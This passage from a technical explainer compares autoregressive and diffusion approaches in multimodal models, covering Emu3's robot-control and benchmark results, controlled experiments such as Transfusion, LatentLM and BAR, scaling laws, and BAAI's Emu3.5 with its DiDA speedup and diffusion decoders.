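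### Robot control

For the *Nature* version, BAAI added a robot-control test that uses CALVIN. A separate paper, *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes an Emu3-based robot model called UniVLA in detail. The researchers, from BAAI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and other institutions, started with the weights from the first stage of Emu3's pre-training.

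UniVLA receives an instruction, followed by alternating camera images and movements. Emu3's vision tokenizer converts the images into tokens. For the movements, a program takes ten steps of motion at a time, rewrites them as a combination of slow and fast waves, and encodes the result with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. These tokens replace 1,024 entries in the text vocabulary, so the transformer stays the same size.

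Each CALVIN trial has five instructions, and the score is the average number that the simulated arm completes. If P₁ is the share of trials in which it completes at least one task, P₂ the share in which it completes at least two, and so on, then

score = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅

For UniVLA, that is 0.985 + 0.961 + 0.931 + 0.899 + 0.851 = 4.63, compared with 4.49 for the best earlier model in the comparison. The training data for this test included the environment the arm worked in. In an environment new to the model, UniVLA scored 4.41, compared with 4.28 for the best earlier model.

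Emu3's pre-training did not achieve this on its own. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned its weights on movements alone, the score was 1.46, far below those of earlier robot models. It rose to 4.61 when they first trained the model on 622,000 robot videos to predict upcoming images from the instruction and the images so far. This training needed no record of the robots' movements. Training first on movements from other robots instead lowered the score to 0.52, probably because different robots encode their movements differently. Even without the extra videos, UniVLA reached 4.42 when it was also trained to predict the next camera images during fine-tuning.

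Learning to predict images therefore accounts for most of the result. Robot models that use diffusion have also done well. *Unified Diffusion VLA* (2025) reports that a discrete diffusion model scored higher than a version of UniVLA without access to past frames, which scored 4.26. *MMaDA-VLA* (2026) reports 4.78 for another diffusion model, higher than either of UniVLA's main results.

Wang and colleagues also made a first attempt at applying UniVLA to driving, one of the uses BAAI's director had named. UniVLA scored 81.7 on the NAVSIM benchmark, while specialised systems scored between 83.0 and 84.0. It came close using only a front camera, whereas the others used several cameras and one also used a laser scanner.

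### The same tests in 2026

Open models have since scored well above Emu3. The newer results below come from Wei and colleagues, *MMaDA-VLA* and *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026). *SenseNova-U1.5* describes an open unified model that uses autoregression for text and flow matching for images. OCRBench scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the CALVIN score is UniVLA's.

| Test | Emu3 | A rival in the 2024–25 comparisons | Newer models |
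|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.54; 0.66 with rewriting | Stable Diffusion 3: 0.74 | SenseNova-U1.5: 0.92 |
| DPG-Bench | 81.6 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium: 84.1 | Qwen-Image: 88.3; PixelUMM: 85.7 |
| VBench | 81.0 | Gen-3: 82.3 | Lance: 85.1; PixelUMM: 83.2 |
| OCRBench | 68.7 | LLaVA-1.6: 53.2 | Qwen3.5-9B: 89.2; SenseNova-U1.5: 82.5 |
| MMMU | 31.6 | LLaVA-1.6: 35.1 | Qwen3.5-9B: 78.4; SenseNova-U1.5: 73.9 |
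| MMBench | 58.5 | LLaVA-1.6: 67.4 | SenseNova-U1.5: 90.5; Qwen3.5-9B: 90.1 |
| CALVIN | 4.63 | RoboVLMs: 4.49 | MMaDA-VLA: 4.78 |

The biggest change is on MMMU, where models of roughly Emu3's size now score more than twice as high. Much of this gain has little to do with vision. SenseNova-U1.5 started from Qwen3, a much stronger language model than those of 2024, and the version in the table writes out its reasoning before answering.

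Autoregressive models, as well as hybrids, have now beaten Emu3's GenEval score of 0.54. *SenseNova-U1.5* includes two models in its comparison that it classes as discrete and autoregressive, OneCAT at 0.90 and LongCat-Next at 0.84.

Differences between scores this high mean little, however. GenEval can score only what its object detector recognises, a limitation that *DynEval* (2026) criticises. *EPIC* (2026) calls the benchmark substantially saturated and describes an audit of 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures, of which GPT-5.5 rated 190 correct. GPT-5.5 makes mistakes too, but with that many disputed failures, a lead of a few hundredths may reflect how easily the detector recognises a model's images.

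Researchers have therefore begun to use GenEval2, which has harder prompts. SenseNova-U1.5 scores 0.55 on it, and Qwen-Image scores 0.42. Rewriting the prompts raises SenseNova-U1.5's score to 0.71, so rewriting still makes a large difference two years after BAAI used it for Emu3.

Later comparisons can also omit the conditions under which a score was obtained. Wei and colleagues list Emu3 at 0.66 on GenEval and 81.6 on DPG-Bench, without marking whether the prompts were rewritten. No single version of Emu3 achieved both scores. The GenEval score comes from the model before DPO, with rewritten prompts, and the DPG-Bench score comes from the model after DPO.

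### Viability and cause

In BAAI's table, Chameleon has a GenEval score of 0.39 and an FID of 26.7, and LlamaGen, another autoregressive generator, has a GenEval score of 0.32. Emu3 did much better with the same basic method and also handled video. These results show that the method is viable, even though Emu3 only tied with SDXL on short prompts and scored below LLaVA-1.6 on most of the twelve understanding tests.

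It is unclear whether autoregression caused Emu3's good scores, because Emu3 also differs from SDXL in its training images, captions, size and tuning, any of which could explain a lead or a deficit. DPO alone, which left the method unchanged, lowered Emu3's GenEval score with rewritten prompts from 0.66 to 0.64 and raised its FID from 12.8 to 19.3. Wei and colleagues warn that their tables cannot show which architecture is superior, because the models learned from different data.

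Their model, PixelUMM, is a good example of how large such effects can be. It closely resembles SenseNova-U1.5. Both start from Qwen3, have about 8 billion parameters for understanding and another 8 billion for generation, and take in raw pixels without a pretrained image encoder. Both generate text by autoregression and images by flow matching. Yet PixelUMM scores 41.7 on MMMU and 0.77 on GenEval, while SenseNova-U1.5 scores 73.9 and 0.92.

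The two models differ in some details, such as the size of their image patches, but their training differs far more. The 32-point gap on MMMU is twice as large as any gap between Emu3 and LLaVA-1.6 on BAAI's twelve tests. A fair comparison of methods therefore needs models trained on the same data with the same computing power.

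## Experiments that hold data and computing power equal

A few research teams have trained autoregressive and diffusion models side by side on the same data. Their models are small by commercial standards, and most of the experiments still change more than one thing at a time.

### Transfusion against a Chameleon-style model

In August 2024, a month before the Emu3 preprint, a team mostly from Meta reported a direct comparison in *Transfusion*. They trained a series of hybrids and a series of all-autoregressive models that followed Chameleon's method, both ranging from 0.16 to 7 billion parameters. The largest models trained on half a trillion tokens, split equally between text and captioned photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. The image compressors had the same architecture and training, except that the Chameleon-style one rounded its vectors to a codebook of 16,384 entries.

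A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For the largest models, that is

6 × 7 billion × 0.5 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²² operations

The team fitted trend lines to the results to estimate what share of this computation a hybrid would need to match the largest Chameleon-style model. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and the caption score measures how closely its captions resemble human-written ones.

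| Measure | Hybrid, 7B | Chameleon-style, 7B | Computation the hybrid needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID of generated images (lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 3% |
| CLIP similarity of image and prompt | 25.5 | 24.3 | 32% |
| Caption score | 27.2 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 49% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 4.28 | 4.69 | 53% |
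| Average accuracy on text benchmarks | 61.5 | 59.1 | 60% |

The hybrid's lead on text is surprising because both models predict text in the same way. To find the cause, the team started from the Llama 2 recipe at 0.76 billion parameters, which gave a perplexity of 10.1 on web text. Adding image diffusion raised it to 10.4. For the Chameleon-style model, the changes that keep training stable raised it from 10.1 to 11.0, and adding image tokens then raised it to 11.8. About half of that model's text penalty came from the stability changes. Chameleon's training had become unstable without them, but BAAI kept Emu3 closer to Llama 2, so Emu3 may not have this part of the penalty.

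The two designs differ in attention as well as rounding. In the hybrid, the patches of an image can attend to one another in both directions. When the team removed this from a 0.76-billion-parameter hybrid, its FID worsened from 20.3 to 61.3. One-way attention is part of ordinary next-token prediction, so the comparison between the two designs is a fair test of Chameleon as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of discrete tokens.

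The hybrid also represents each image with 256 vectors, while the Chameleon-style tokenizer uses 1,024 tokens, so the hybrid trains on about four times as many images for the same number of tokens. The extra images probably matter little for image quality, because a hybrid that used 1,024 vectors per image had almost the same FID (21.0). But that version's caption score was 12.0 instead of 16.0, so the extra images may explain part of the hybrid's lead in captioning.

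### Hybrid training from scratch

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) started from the Transfusion design and studied what makes it work. The team, from Meta and New York University, trained the transformer from random parameters. Most unified models start from an already trained language model, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from images. The team's standard model uses 1.5 billion parameters for each token, and the longest runs covered about a trillion tokens of text, video, captioned images and robot navigation.

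The experiments compared several ways of representing an image: the compressors of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, three encoders trained to recognise what a picture shows, and raw pixels. SigLIP 2, one of the recognition encoders, did best. Replacing Stable Diffusion's compressor with it raised the DPG-Bench score from 0.47 to 0.57 and slightly improved text perplexity, from 15.13 to 15.06. It also beat a BAGEL-style pair of encoders, one for understanding and one for generation.

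SigLIP 2 had already learned from captioned images before the experiment, so "from scratch" applies only to the transformer. The encoder also discards detail. The team could recover an image from its first layer with a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.6 decibels, but only 20.9 from its last. Image scores were still better with SigLIP 2, which agrees with the findings of Tao and colleagues and of UniAR's developers, who also preferred recognition encoders.

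*Beyond Language Modeling* tested whether vision harms language by comparing a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding raw video slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text, while adding captioned web images worsened it. The paper's ICML 2026 summary attributes more of the harm to the wording of captions than to the images. On a second collection of text that was less like the training data, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone.

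Much of the remaining competition between text and images came from their shared weights. Giving each its own feed-forward layers lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, lowered it to 12.49 and raised the DPG-Bench score to 0.63. This model uses no more computation per token but has many more parameters in total. Most of its subnetworks came to specialize in text, although they weren't designed to.

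None of this tests discrete autoregression. Tong and colleagues call their design "a single autoregressive model" because it generates video frame by frame, but it generates each frame by flow matching. They show that vision and language can coexist when the model generates images by diffusion. The small *Transfusion* test is more relevant to whether they coexist as well in a model like Emu3. In that test, image tokens added 0.8 to text perplexity on top of the effect of the stability changes, while diffusion added 0.3.

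### How data needs grow with size

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss changes with its size and training data. For a fixed amount of computation C, researchers train models of several sizes and look for the size N and number of tokens D that give the lowest loss. As C grows, the best choices usually follow

N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1

For text, Tong and colleagues found a = 0.47 and b = 0.53, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. For images, they found 0.37 and 0.63, so the data should grow much faster. Rewriting both rules in terms of model size shows how far they diverge:

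D for text ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) ≈ N^1.13

D for images ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) ≈ N^1.70

The ratio of image data to text data that a model needs grows as N^0.57, where N is the model's size. If a model becomes 100 times larger, that ratio rises by a factor of about 14. A developer must then either give the model too few images or use extra computation on text. With mixture-of-experts models, the exponents for data were closer, at 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images.

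Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, reached different figures. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion image tokens. For text, they found exponents of about 0.65 for model size and 0.35 for data. The disagreement on text alone suggests that such exponents depend heavily on the architecture, the data and how researchers measure the loss, so either set would need testing on Emu3 before being applied to it.

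Wu and colleagues also estimated how much more computation a language model needs to match the loss of a text-only model when it also trains on images. The increase was 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% when image tokens numbered 10%, 20% and 30% of the text tokens, respectively. With the amount of text held fixed, adding images left average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks about the same. Accuracy on written puzzles about mazes and maps improved, and the gain grew with model size, so the models had evidently learned something about space from images that they could apply to text alone.

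The models take in images as continuous patches but do not generate them. *More Than Seeing* (2026), a follow-up, states that this kind of training computes the loss only on text tokens. The results therefore support learning from images and text together, but they cannot show whether a model should generate images by autoregression or diffusion.

### Next-token prediction without discrete tokens

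LatentLM, from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University, predicts one token at a time with one-way attention, as Emu3 does, but its image tokens are continuous. A small diffusion head generates each one, as in MAR. This design separates Emu3's token-by-token prediction from its use of discrete image tokens, which the Chameleon comparison does not do.

*Multimodal Latent Language Modeling with Next-Token Diffusion* (Sun, Bao and colleagues, 2024) compared LatentLM with diffusion transformers, which denoise a whole image at once. Both were trained at four sizes, from 455 million to 3.68 billion parameters, for 75,000 steps on ImageNet. LatentLM had the better FID at every size. With the largest models and batches of 128 images, it also generated 2.47 times as many images per second, because only its small head runs repeatedly for each token. The quality advantage may be small after longer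 training. A 479-million-parameter LatentLM eventually reached an FID of 2.24, while a published diffusion transformer with 675 million parameters reached 2.27.

Their most useful experiment for the dispute over Emu3 compares all three designs on text and images together. Each model had a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, half of them from text-only documents.

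| Measure | Discrete tokens | Transfusion design | LatentLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity (lower is better) | 2.79 | 2.74 | 2.73 |
| FID of generated images (lower is better) | 16.92 | 16.10 | 14.54 |
| CLIP similarity of image and prompt | 29.33 | 28.66 | 28.75 |
| Caption score | 37.4 | 43.4 | 54.5 |
| Accuracy on questions about images (VQAv2) | 30.2 | 35.4 | 38.7 |

The discrete model's FID is only 0.8 worse than the Transfusion design's, compared with a gap of 12.8 in Meta's experiment, and its images matched the prompts best. The teams used different tokenizers, model sizes and data, so the penalty for discrete autoregression evidently depends a lot on how well a team implements it. In both experiments, the discrete model was weakest at describing images. Sun and colleagues also found that its image quality seemed to stop improving with more training.

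LatentLM beat the Transfusion design on all five measures, which supports BAAI's preference for next-token prediction but not its choice of discrete tokens. The difference in captions is large probably in part because Transfusion adds noise to its images during training, including those it has to describe. When the *Transfusion* team limited this noise in a small model, the caption score rose from 25.4 to 29.4.

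Sharing a tokenizer doesn't always make a comparison fair. Sun and colleagues trained theirs by adding random noise ε to the encoder's output μ:

z = μ + σ · ε

Adding noise to the vectors makes the decoder learn to reconstruct an image from slightly wrong ones. This suits LatentLM, which generates each token from earlier ones that may contain errors. Without guidance, its FID improved steadily as the team increased the noise, while the diffusion transformer's FID changed much less. Tokenizers that other developers had tuned for diffusion worked poorly with LatentLM, so testing both models with one of them would have made autoregression look worse than it is.

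The team also compared LatentLM with VALL-E 2, a speech model that predicts discrete audio codes, using the same transformer architecture and training recordings. LatentLM needed 7.5 steps per second of speech instead of 75. It imitated the speaker's voice slightly better (0.656 against 0.643 on a similarity scale) and made fewer word errors (1.2% against 1.5%). Continuous tokens can therefore shorten the sequence considerably, which addresses one of autoregression's main drawbacks.

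### How much work does the diffusion head do?

If a model predicts tokens in order but uses diffusion to produce each one, its success could be credited to either autoregression or diffusion. The Chinese company StepFun investigated this with NextStep-1, a 14-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5. The model's standard head uses flow matching and has 157 million parameters. In *NextStep-1* (2025), the team replaced this head with new ones of three sizes and trained each for 10,000 steps.

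| Head | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 157 million | 0.59 | 85.15 |
| New, 40 million | 0.55 | 83.46 |
| New, 157 million | 0.55 | 84.68 |
| New, 528 million | 0.56 | 85.50 |

The largest head has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, but using it raised the model's score by only 0.01 on GenEval and two points on DPG-Bench. The StepFun team concluded that the transformer does the essential generative work and that the head is a lightweight sampler. They therefore count NextStep-1 as purely autoregressive.

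The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. The team didn't retrain the transformer, which had already trained for more than 300,000 steps with a flow-matching head. The results therefore show that a small head is enough once the transformer provides good information about the next patch, but not that the transformer could have learned to provide it without the flow-matching loss, or equally well with a 40-million-parameter head from the start. Still, the small head is unlikely to determine what a picture contains, because it is less than 0.3% the size of the transformer.

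NextStep-1 also shows a problem that continuous tokens can cause. With strong guidance, the average and spread of its token values drifted as the model generated an image, and grey patches appeared. The team fixed this by normalizing the tokenizer's output. They also found, like Sun and colleagues, that a noisier tokenizer gave better images, even though it raised the transformer's training loss. Some noise and grid patterns remained. *BitDance* (2026) describes such drift as a general weakness of continuous tokens in long sequences and uses binary tokens to avoid it. Since drift grows with sequence length, tests on small images could overstate how well continuous tokens would work for Emu3's five-second videos.

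### Discrete and continuous tokens with equal bits

Transfusion's comparison with Chameleon gave the two image compressors the same architecture but not the same capacity. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling*, propose counting bits, which gives 14 for a token from a 16,384-entry codebook and 16 for each number in a continuous token. By this count, the Chameleon-style model had

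1,024 × 14 = 14,336 bits per picture

and the hybrid had

1,024 × 8 × 16 = 131,072 bits per picture

or about nine times as many. Not all of those bits carry useful information, but the difference is large enough to matter.

Yu and colleagues, from Amazon, then trained a series of discrete tokenizers on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Each used 256 tokens, with between 10 and 256 bits per token. Reconstructions improved steadily with more bits. At 65,536 bits, the same as Stable Diffusion's compressor, the discrete tokenizer's reconstructions had an FID of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for Stable Diffusion's. With a quarter of the bits, the discrete tokenizer was still ahead, at 0.50. This shows that rounding alone need not make reconstructions worse, but it doesn't prove that discrete tokens are better, because the Amazon team also had a newer design and an encoder that started from SigLIP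 2.

Emu3's tokenizer would use 15,360 bits for a picture of this size, nearly as many as the 16,384 the Amazon tokenizer used when it beat Stable Diffusion's. Emu3's blurred detail may therefore come more from how BAAI trained its tokenizer than from the number of bits. However, ImageNet photographs are a narrower test than the images and video Emu3 has to handle.

A transformer's standard output layer scores every codebook entry, so larger codebooks take more memory. The Amazon team ran out of memory beyond 18 bits, or 262,144 entries. Predicting all of a token's bits at once avoided the limit but gave worse images. Their solution, BAR, has the transformer predict one token after another while a small head fills in each token's hidden bits over a few rounds. BAR reached an FID of 0.99 on ImageNet, better than the leading discrete and continuous models in the comparison. A 415-million-parameter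 version reached 1.13 and ran 3.68 times as fast as a leading continuous model.

BAR is the strongest recent result in favour of discrete tokens, but it also resembles diffusion. Yu and colleagues compare its head to denoising, and the head fills in hidden bits over several rounds, which is a small case of masked discrete diffusion. Like NextStep-1, BAR has a transformer that works in sequence and a head that refines each token. In the experiments, BAR generates pictures from a label, so the results don't show whether it would do as well with long prompts or alongside text.

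The amount of available data and computation can also change which method wins, so a comparison at a single budget can favour either side. *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) compared diffusion, masked-token and next-token models for generating images. Next-token prediction gave the best image quality with small computing budgets, but the trends suggested that diffusion would catch up at larger ones. For text, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared 100 masked diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models and also found that diffusion had an advantage when data were scarce.

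### Does learning to generate improve understanding?

The evidence that generation helps understanding is mixed, and there is clearer evidence that understanding helps generation. When Tong and colleagues kept the amount of visual data fixed and added text, their models generated better images, but adding visual data had little effect on text.

They also found some benefit for understanding. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images, plus 80 billion of text, captioned images or video, all answered questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of image questions alone. The video result is the most relevant, since a hybrid learns only frame generation from unlabelled video. But plain text helped too, so general variety in the training data explains at least part of the gain.

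The kind of image a model learns to generate also affects its understanding scores. In experiments by Su and colleagues, learning only to reproduce the original picture raised some scores and lowered others. Adding depth maps and object outlines worked better. To generate a depth map, the model has to work out which object is nearer, while copying a photograph mainly requires reproducing colours and textures. But even the full method raised the scores of Show-o, the only one of the three models with codebook image tokens, by just 0.2 to 1.7 points.

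Training only for understanding can also destroy a model's ability to generate images. It cut the GenEval score of Harmon, which uses one image encoder for both tasks, from 71.4 to 0.3 out of 100. The two skills can evidently share weights without supporting each other.

*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) evaluates more than 30 models and compares unified ones with the vision-language models they were built from. The unified models generally did worse than the originals on standard understanding tasks. Because the benchmark compares finished models, whose developers also changed the training data, it cannot isolate the effect of generation. The results do suggest that any benefit from generation is usually too small to offset the losses from the rest of the conversion.

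A model may not be able to put into words what it gains from learning to generate images. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to reproduce images accurately but could not reliably describe them. It also cites work showing that transfer between generation and question-answering was uneven and depended on the concept.

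*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) tests whether the images a model generates help it solve visual problems. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compares single models with pipelines of separate models. In September 2026, it still described the question of when understanding and generation help each other as unresolved.

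### Comparisons still missing

No published experiment appears to compare the best version of Emu3's approach with the best version of a hybrid. The largest discrete-token model tested in a controlled comparison, in the *Transfusion* study, had 7 billion parameters, a tokenizer trained to reproduce pixels, and a maximum image size of 256 by 256. A fair comparison would give the autoregressive model a tokenizer like UniAR's or BAR's, give the hybrid an equally good continuous one, and train both on the same text and images.

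A larger gap is that the controlled comparisons of discrete and continuous unified models cover only still images, even though Emu3 stands out among discrete models for generating video. Tong and colleagues did train on video, but only with flow matching. So it is unknown how quickly models that use discrete video tokens improve with more data, or whether they follow the same scaling laws. The loss curves BAAI published for Emu3.5 cover its own autoregressive model and include no diffusion model for comparison.

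Most of these experiments also stop before preference training and reinforcement learning, where autoregression's exact probabilities are an advantage. Nobody has trained matched autoregressive and hybrid models with the same rewards to see which improves more. Researchers also haven't shown whether generating images token by token improves a model's image understanding more than generating them by diffusion does.

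## What BAAI changed in its later models

There is no full-scale comparison, but BAAI's later models offer another kind of evidence, because an organisation that favours autoregression has little reason to add diffusion unless it helps. Emu3.5, released in October 2025, still learns by next-token prediction, but BAAI added diffusion to generate images faster, sharpen them and turn still frames into video.

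### The cost of one token at a time

Emu3 generates a 512 by 512 image by predicting 4,096 tokens in sequence. An ordinary diffusion model takes perhaps 50 steps, and one distilled to imitate the full process in fewer steps may take only four. Each diffusion step requires more computation than predicting one token because it updates the whole image, but a processor can do most of that work in parallel.

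BAAI reports in *Emu3.5* that Emu3 took 260 seconds to generate a 720 by 720 image with plain software. FlagScale, BAAI's software for training and running large models, cut this to 68 seconds, or about 8 milliseconds per token. That would be fine for text, since it is far faster than anyone reads. But at the same rate, the 122,880 tokens of a five-second clip would take about 17 minutes, and probably longer because attention slows down as the sequence grows.

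Other developers have looked for ways to take fewer steps without giving up autoregression. UniAR predicts more bits at each step. Next-scale prediction, which *OneCAT* (2025) uses in a unified model, generates the whole picture several times, from coarse to fine. The tokenizer first describes the picture with a single token. It then records what that token missed in a grid of 2 by 2 tokens, what is still missing in a grid of 4 by 4, and so on. The model predicts one complete grid R at a time:

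p(R₁, …, R_K) = ∏ₖ p(Rₖ | R₁, …, Rₖ₋₁)

For a 1,024 by 1,024 image, OneCAT uses 13 grids, the last 64 by 64. Together they hold 10,521 tokens, more than twice as many as the last grid alone, but the transformer predicts them in only 13 steps.

The model predicts the tokens within a grid independently, so they can be inconsistent with each other, and a mistake in a coarse grid can spread to all the finer ones. OneCAT follows the grid-size schedule of Han and colleagues, who reduced this problem by deliberately adding errors to the coarse grids during training.

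OneCAT's 3-billion-parameter version generated a 1,024-pixel image in 2.85 seconds on one H800 processor, while a small version of the hybrid BAGEL took 18.76 seconds. The OneCAT team had to train this small BAGEL because its weights were not public, and distillation would probably have made BAGEL much faster. Still, the result shows that a model can generate images quickly by predicting discrete tokens in a fixed sequence of stages. Whether this counts as a success for autoregression is debatable, because *Scale-Wise VAR is Secretly Discrete Diffusion* treats next-scale prediction as a kind of discrete diffusion.

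### A larger model with shorter sequences

Emu3.5 has 34.1 billion parameters, four times as many as Emu3. BAAI pre-trained it on 10.3 trillion tokens in a first stage and 3.5 trillion in a second. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is

6 × 34.1 billion × 13.8 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

or more than 130 times the computation behind the largest models in the *Transfusion* comparison. Emu3.5 therefore shows that discrete next-token training stays stable at a scale no controlled experiment has reached. But BAAI started from the weights of Qwen3, an existing language model, whereas it had trained Emu3 from random parameters. Emu3.5 is thus weaker evidence that one training run can teach a model language and vision together.

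More than half of the training tokens came from video. BAAI collected about 63 million videos with an average length of 6.5 minutes, or about 790 years of footage. Software cut them into scenes and kept an average of 0.27 frames per second. A speech-recognition program transcribed the soundtracks, and BAAI arranged the frames and transcripts in chronological order. The model learned to predict the next words and the next picture in these sequences.

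Emu3 uses 122,880 tokens for five seconds of continuous motion, whereas most of Emu3.5's video data represents the same five seconds with one or two still frames, which took at most 1,024 tokens each in the first stage. Emu3.5's context is shorter, at 32,768 tokens instead of 131,072, but it still fits about 30 such frames, or roughly two minutes of footage. Emu3.5 can therefore learn how a recipe or a repair proceeds over minutes, but it learns much less about how things move from one moment to the next.

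The new tokenizer shrinks images 16-fold in each direction, instead of eightfold, so a 512 by 512 picture becomes 1,024 tokens, a quarter as many as in Emu3. Its codebook has 131,072 entries, or 2¹⁷, which gives an upper limit of

1,024 × 17 = 17,408 bits per picture

compared with Emu3's 61,440. BAAI says that the new tokenizer nevertheless reconstructs images better, although its published comparison leaves out Emu3's tokenizer. On TokBench at 512 by 512 pixels, a text-recognition program read 41.5% of words after reconstruction by Emu3.5's tokenizer and 11.6% after reconstruction by Chameleon's.

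One likely reason is that BAAI now trained the tokenizer to produce more meaningful tokens as well as to reproduce pictures. It did this by training the inner layers of the tokenizer's decoder to match the output of SigLIP, a recognition encoder of the kind that several other teams preferred. But BAAI also made the tokenizer larger and trained it on many images of text and faces, which could have contributed to the gain.

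With plain software, Emu3.5 takes about as long to generate a 1,024 by 1,024 image as Emu3 would. Its new tokenizer needs only a quarter as many tokens, but each token takes 125 milliseconds, about four times as long as in Emu3, because the model is four times as large. Emu3.5 generates the image's 4,096 tokens in 512 seconds. Emu3 would need 16,384 tokens, which would take about 526 seconds at its speed per token.

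### Rewards for pictures and text

BAAI next fine-tuned Emu3.5 on 150 billion tokens of examples, including image editing, illustrated stories, step-by-step instructions, walks through imaginary places and plans for robots.

It then used reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from language modelling. For each prompt, the model generated eight results, and automatic scorers gave each one a reward r. GRPO compares every result with the others in its group:

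Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes a result's tokens more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. An autoregressive model can compute these probabilities exactly, as it can for DPO.

Some rewards applied to all images, such as those for how attractive a picture is and how well it matches the prompt. Others were specific to a task. A text-recognition program checked the lettering in pictures, and a face-recognition program checked that people still looked like themselves after an edit. BAAI put all the rewards on a scale from 1 to 10 so that none would dominate.

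The average reward rose from about 4.5 to more than 7.1 during training, but a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean better images. *Emu3.5* contains no benchmark scores from before this stage, so readers can't tell how much the stage contributed.

### Discrete Diffusion Adaptation

To make Emu3.5 faster, BAAI developed Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA), which converts the trained model to fill in all the tokens of an image in parallel. As with DiffusionGemma, the speedup comes from reading the model's weights once per round instead of once per token. At 16 bits per parameter, Emu3.5's weights are 68 gigabytes, so generating 4,096 tokens one at a time requires reading about 280 terabytes.

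BAAI's training data for DiDA included images that Emu3.5 had generated, so the converted model learns to produce the kind of image that the slow model would have. Each image appears twice in its training sequence, once as clean tokens and once as a noisy copy, and the transformer learns to recover the clean tokens from the noisy ones.

The arrangement resembles BAGEL's, although BAGEL adds noise to continuous vectors. The noisy tokens can attend to the clean tokens before the image and to one another in both directions. The clean tokens, even those within an image, can attend only to the clean tokens before them, as in the original model.

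The converted model still writes text one token at a time. When it reaches an image, the program fills every position in the grid with a starting value, and the transformer revises the whole grid over several rounds. The finished image then becomes part of the context, and the model returns to writing text. This is block diffusion with a block size of one token for text and the whole grid for images.

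BAAI also had to adapt the software. A scheduler now tracks whether the model is generating text or an image and reserves memory for the next phase. The scheduler, 8-bit arithmetic and some other changes together made generation at least 50% faster on four processors.

The table shows BAAI's measurements. Times are for one image, and GEdit-Bench tests image editing.

| Model and method | Image size | Time, plain software | Time, FlagScale | GenEval | DPG-Bench | GEdit-Bench |
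|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, token by token | 720 × 720 | 260 s | 68 s | 0.66 | 80.60 | – |
| Emu3.5, token by token | 1,024 × 1,024 | 512 s | 120 s | 0.86 | 88.26 | 7.59 |
| Emu3.5 with DiDA | 1,024 × 1,024 | 22 s | 10 s | 0.86 | 87.46 | 7.56 |

BAAI describes the speedup as about 20-fold. It is 23-fold with plain software but 12-fold with FlagScale, which already makes the token-by-token version more than four times as fast. Quality drops slightly, by 0.8 points on DPG-Bench and 0.03 on GEdit-Bench, with no measurable loss on GenEval.

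These three tests may miss clashes between neighbouring tokens, the errors that parallel generation is most likely to cause. A clash hardly matters in a patch of grass, but in the middle of a letter it can make a word unreadable. BAAI tested Emu3.5 on several benchmarks of text in images but published no results for DiDA on any of them.

BAAI calls Emu3.5 the first autoregressive model to rival closed-source diffusion models in both speed and quality. The speed claim is based on the version that generates images by discrete diffusion, but most of the quality scores come from the version that generates them token by token.

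BAAI has released only the slow version of *Emu3.5*. On the model's Hugging Face page, BAAI describes the released models as pure next-token predictors and warns that generating an image may take several minutes. A software update from November 2025 makes them four to five times as fast, about the same gain BAAI got from FlagScale. In August 2026, ten months after the release, BAAI was still promising on the page to release the DiDA weights later, so other researchers can't yet check how well DiDA preserves quality on tests that BAAI left out.

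### Diffusion decoders for pixels and motion

Emu3 turned its tokens into pixels with the tokenizer's decoder. Emu3.5 still has such a decoder, but BAAI added an optional diffusion decoder for images. BAAI started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it to generate an image from Emu3.5's tokens at twice the usual resolution. Distillation then cut the number of steps from 50 to four and made the decoder about ten times as fast. BAAI trained the transformer on images of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so Emu3.5's largest images, about 2,048 pixels a side, depend on the diffusion decoder.

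The diffusion decoder raised the share of words that the TokBench program could read from 41.5% to 51.1%. The improvement was largest for medium-sized text, where the share rose from 39.6% to 53.2%. Both decoders used the same tokens, so the diffusion decoder must have restored legibility that the ordinary decoder lost, either from information in the tokens or from what it had learned in training about how letters look. It did slightly worse on more general measures, though, with an FID of 0.49 for reconstructed images, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary decoder.

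*Emu3.5* doesn't specify which decoder produced the images for the main benchmarks. This matters most for tests of text rendering, where the choice of decoder could affect the score.

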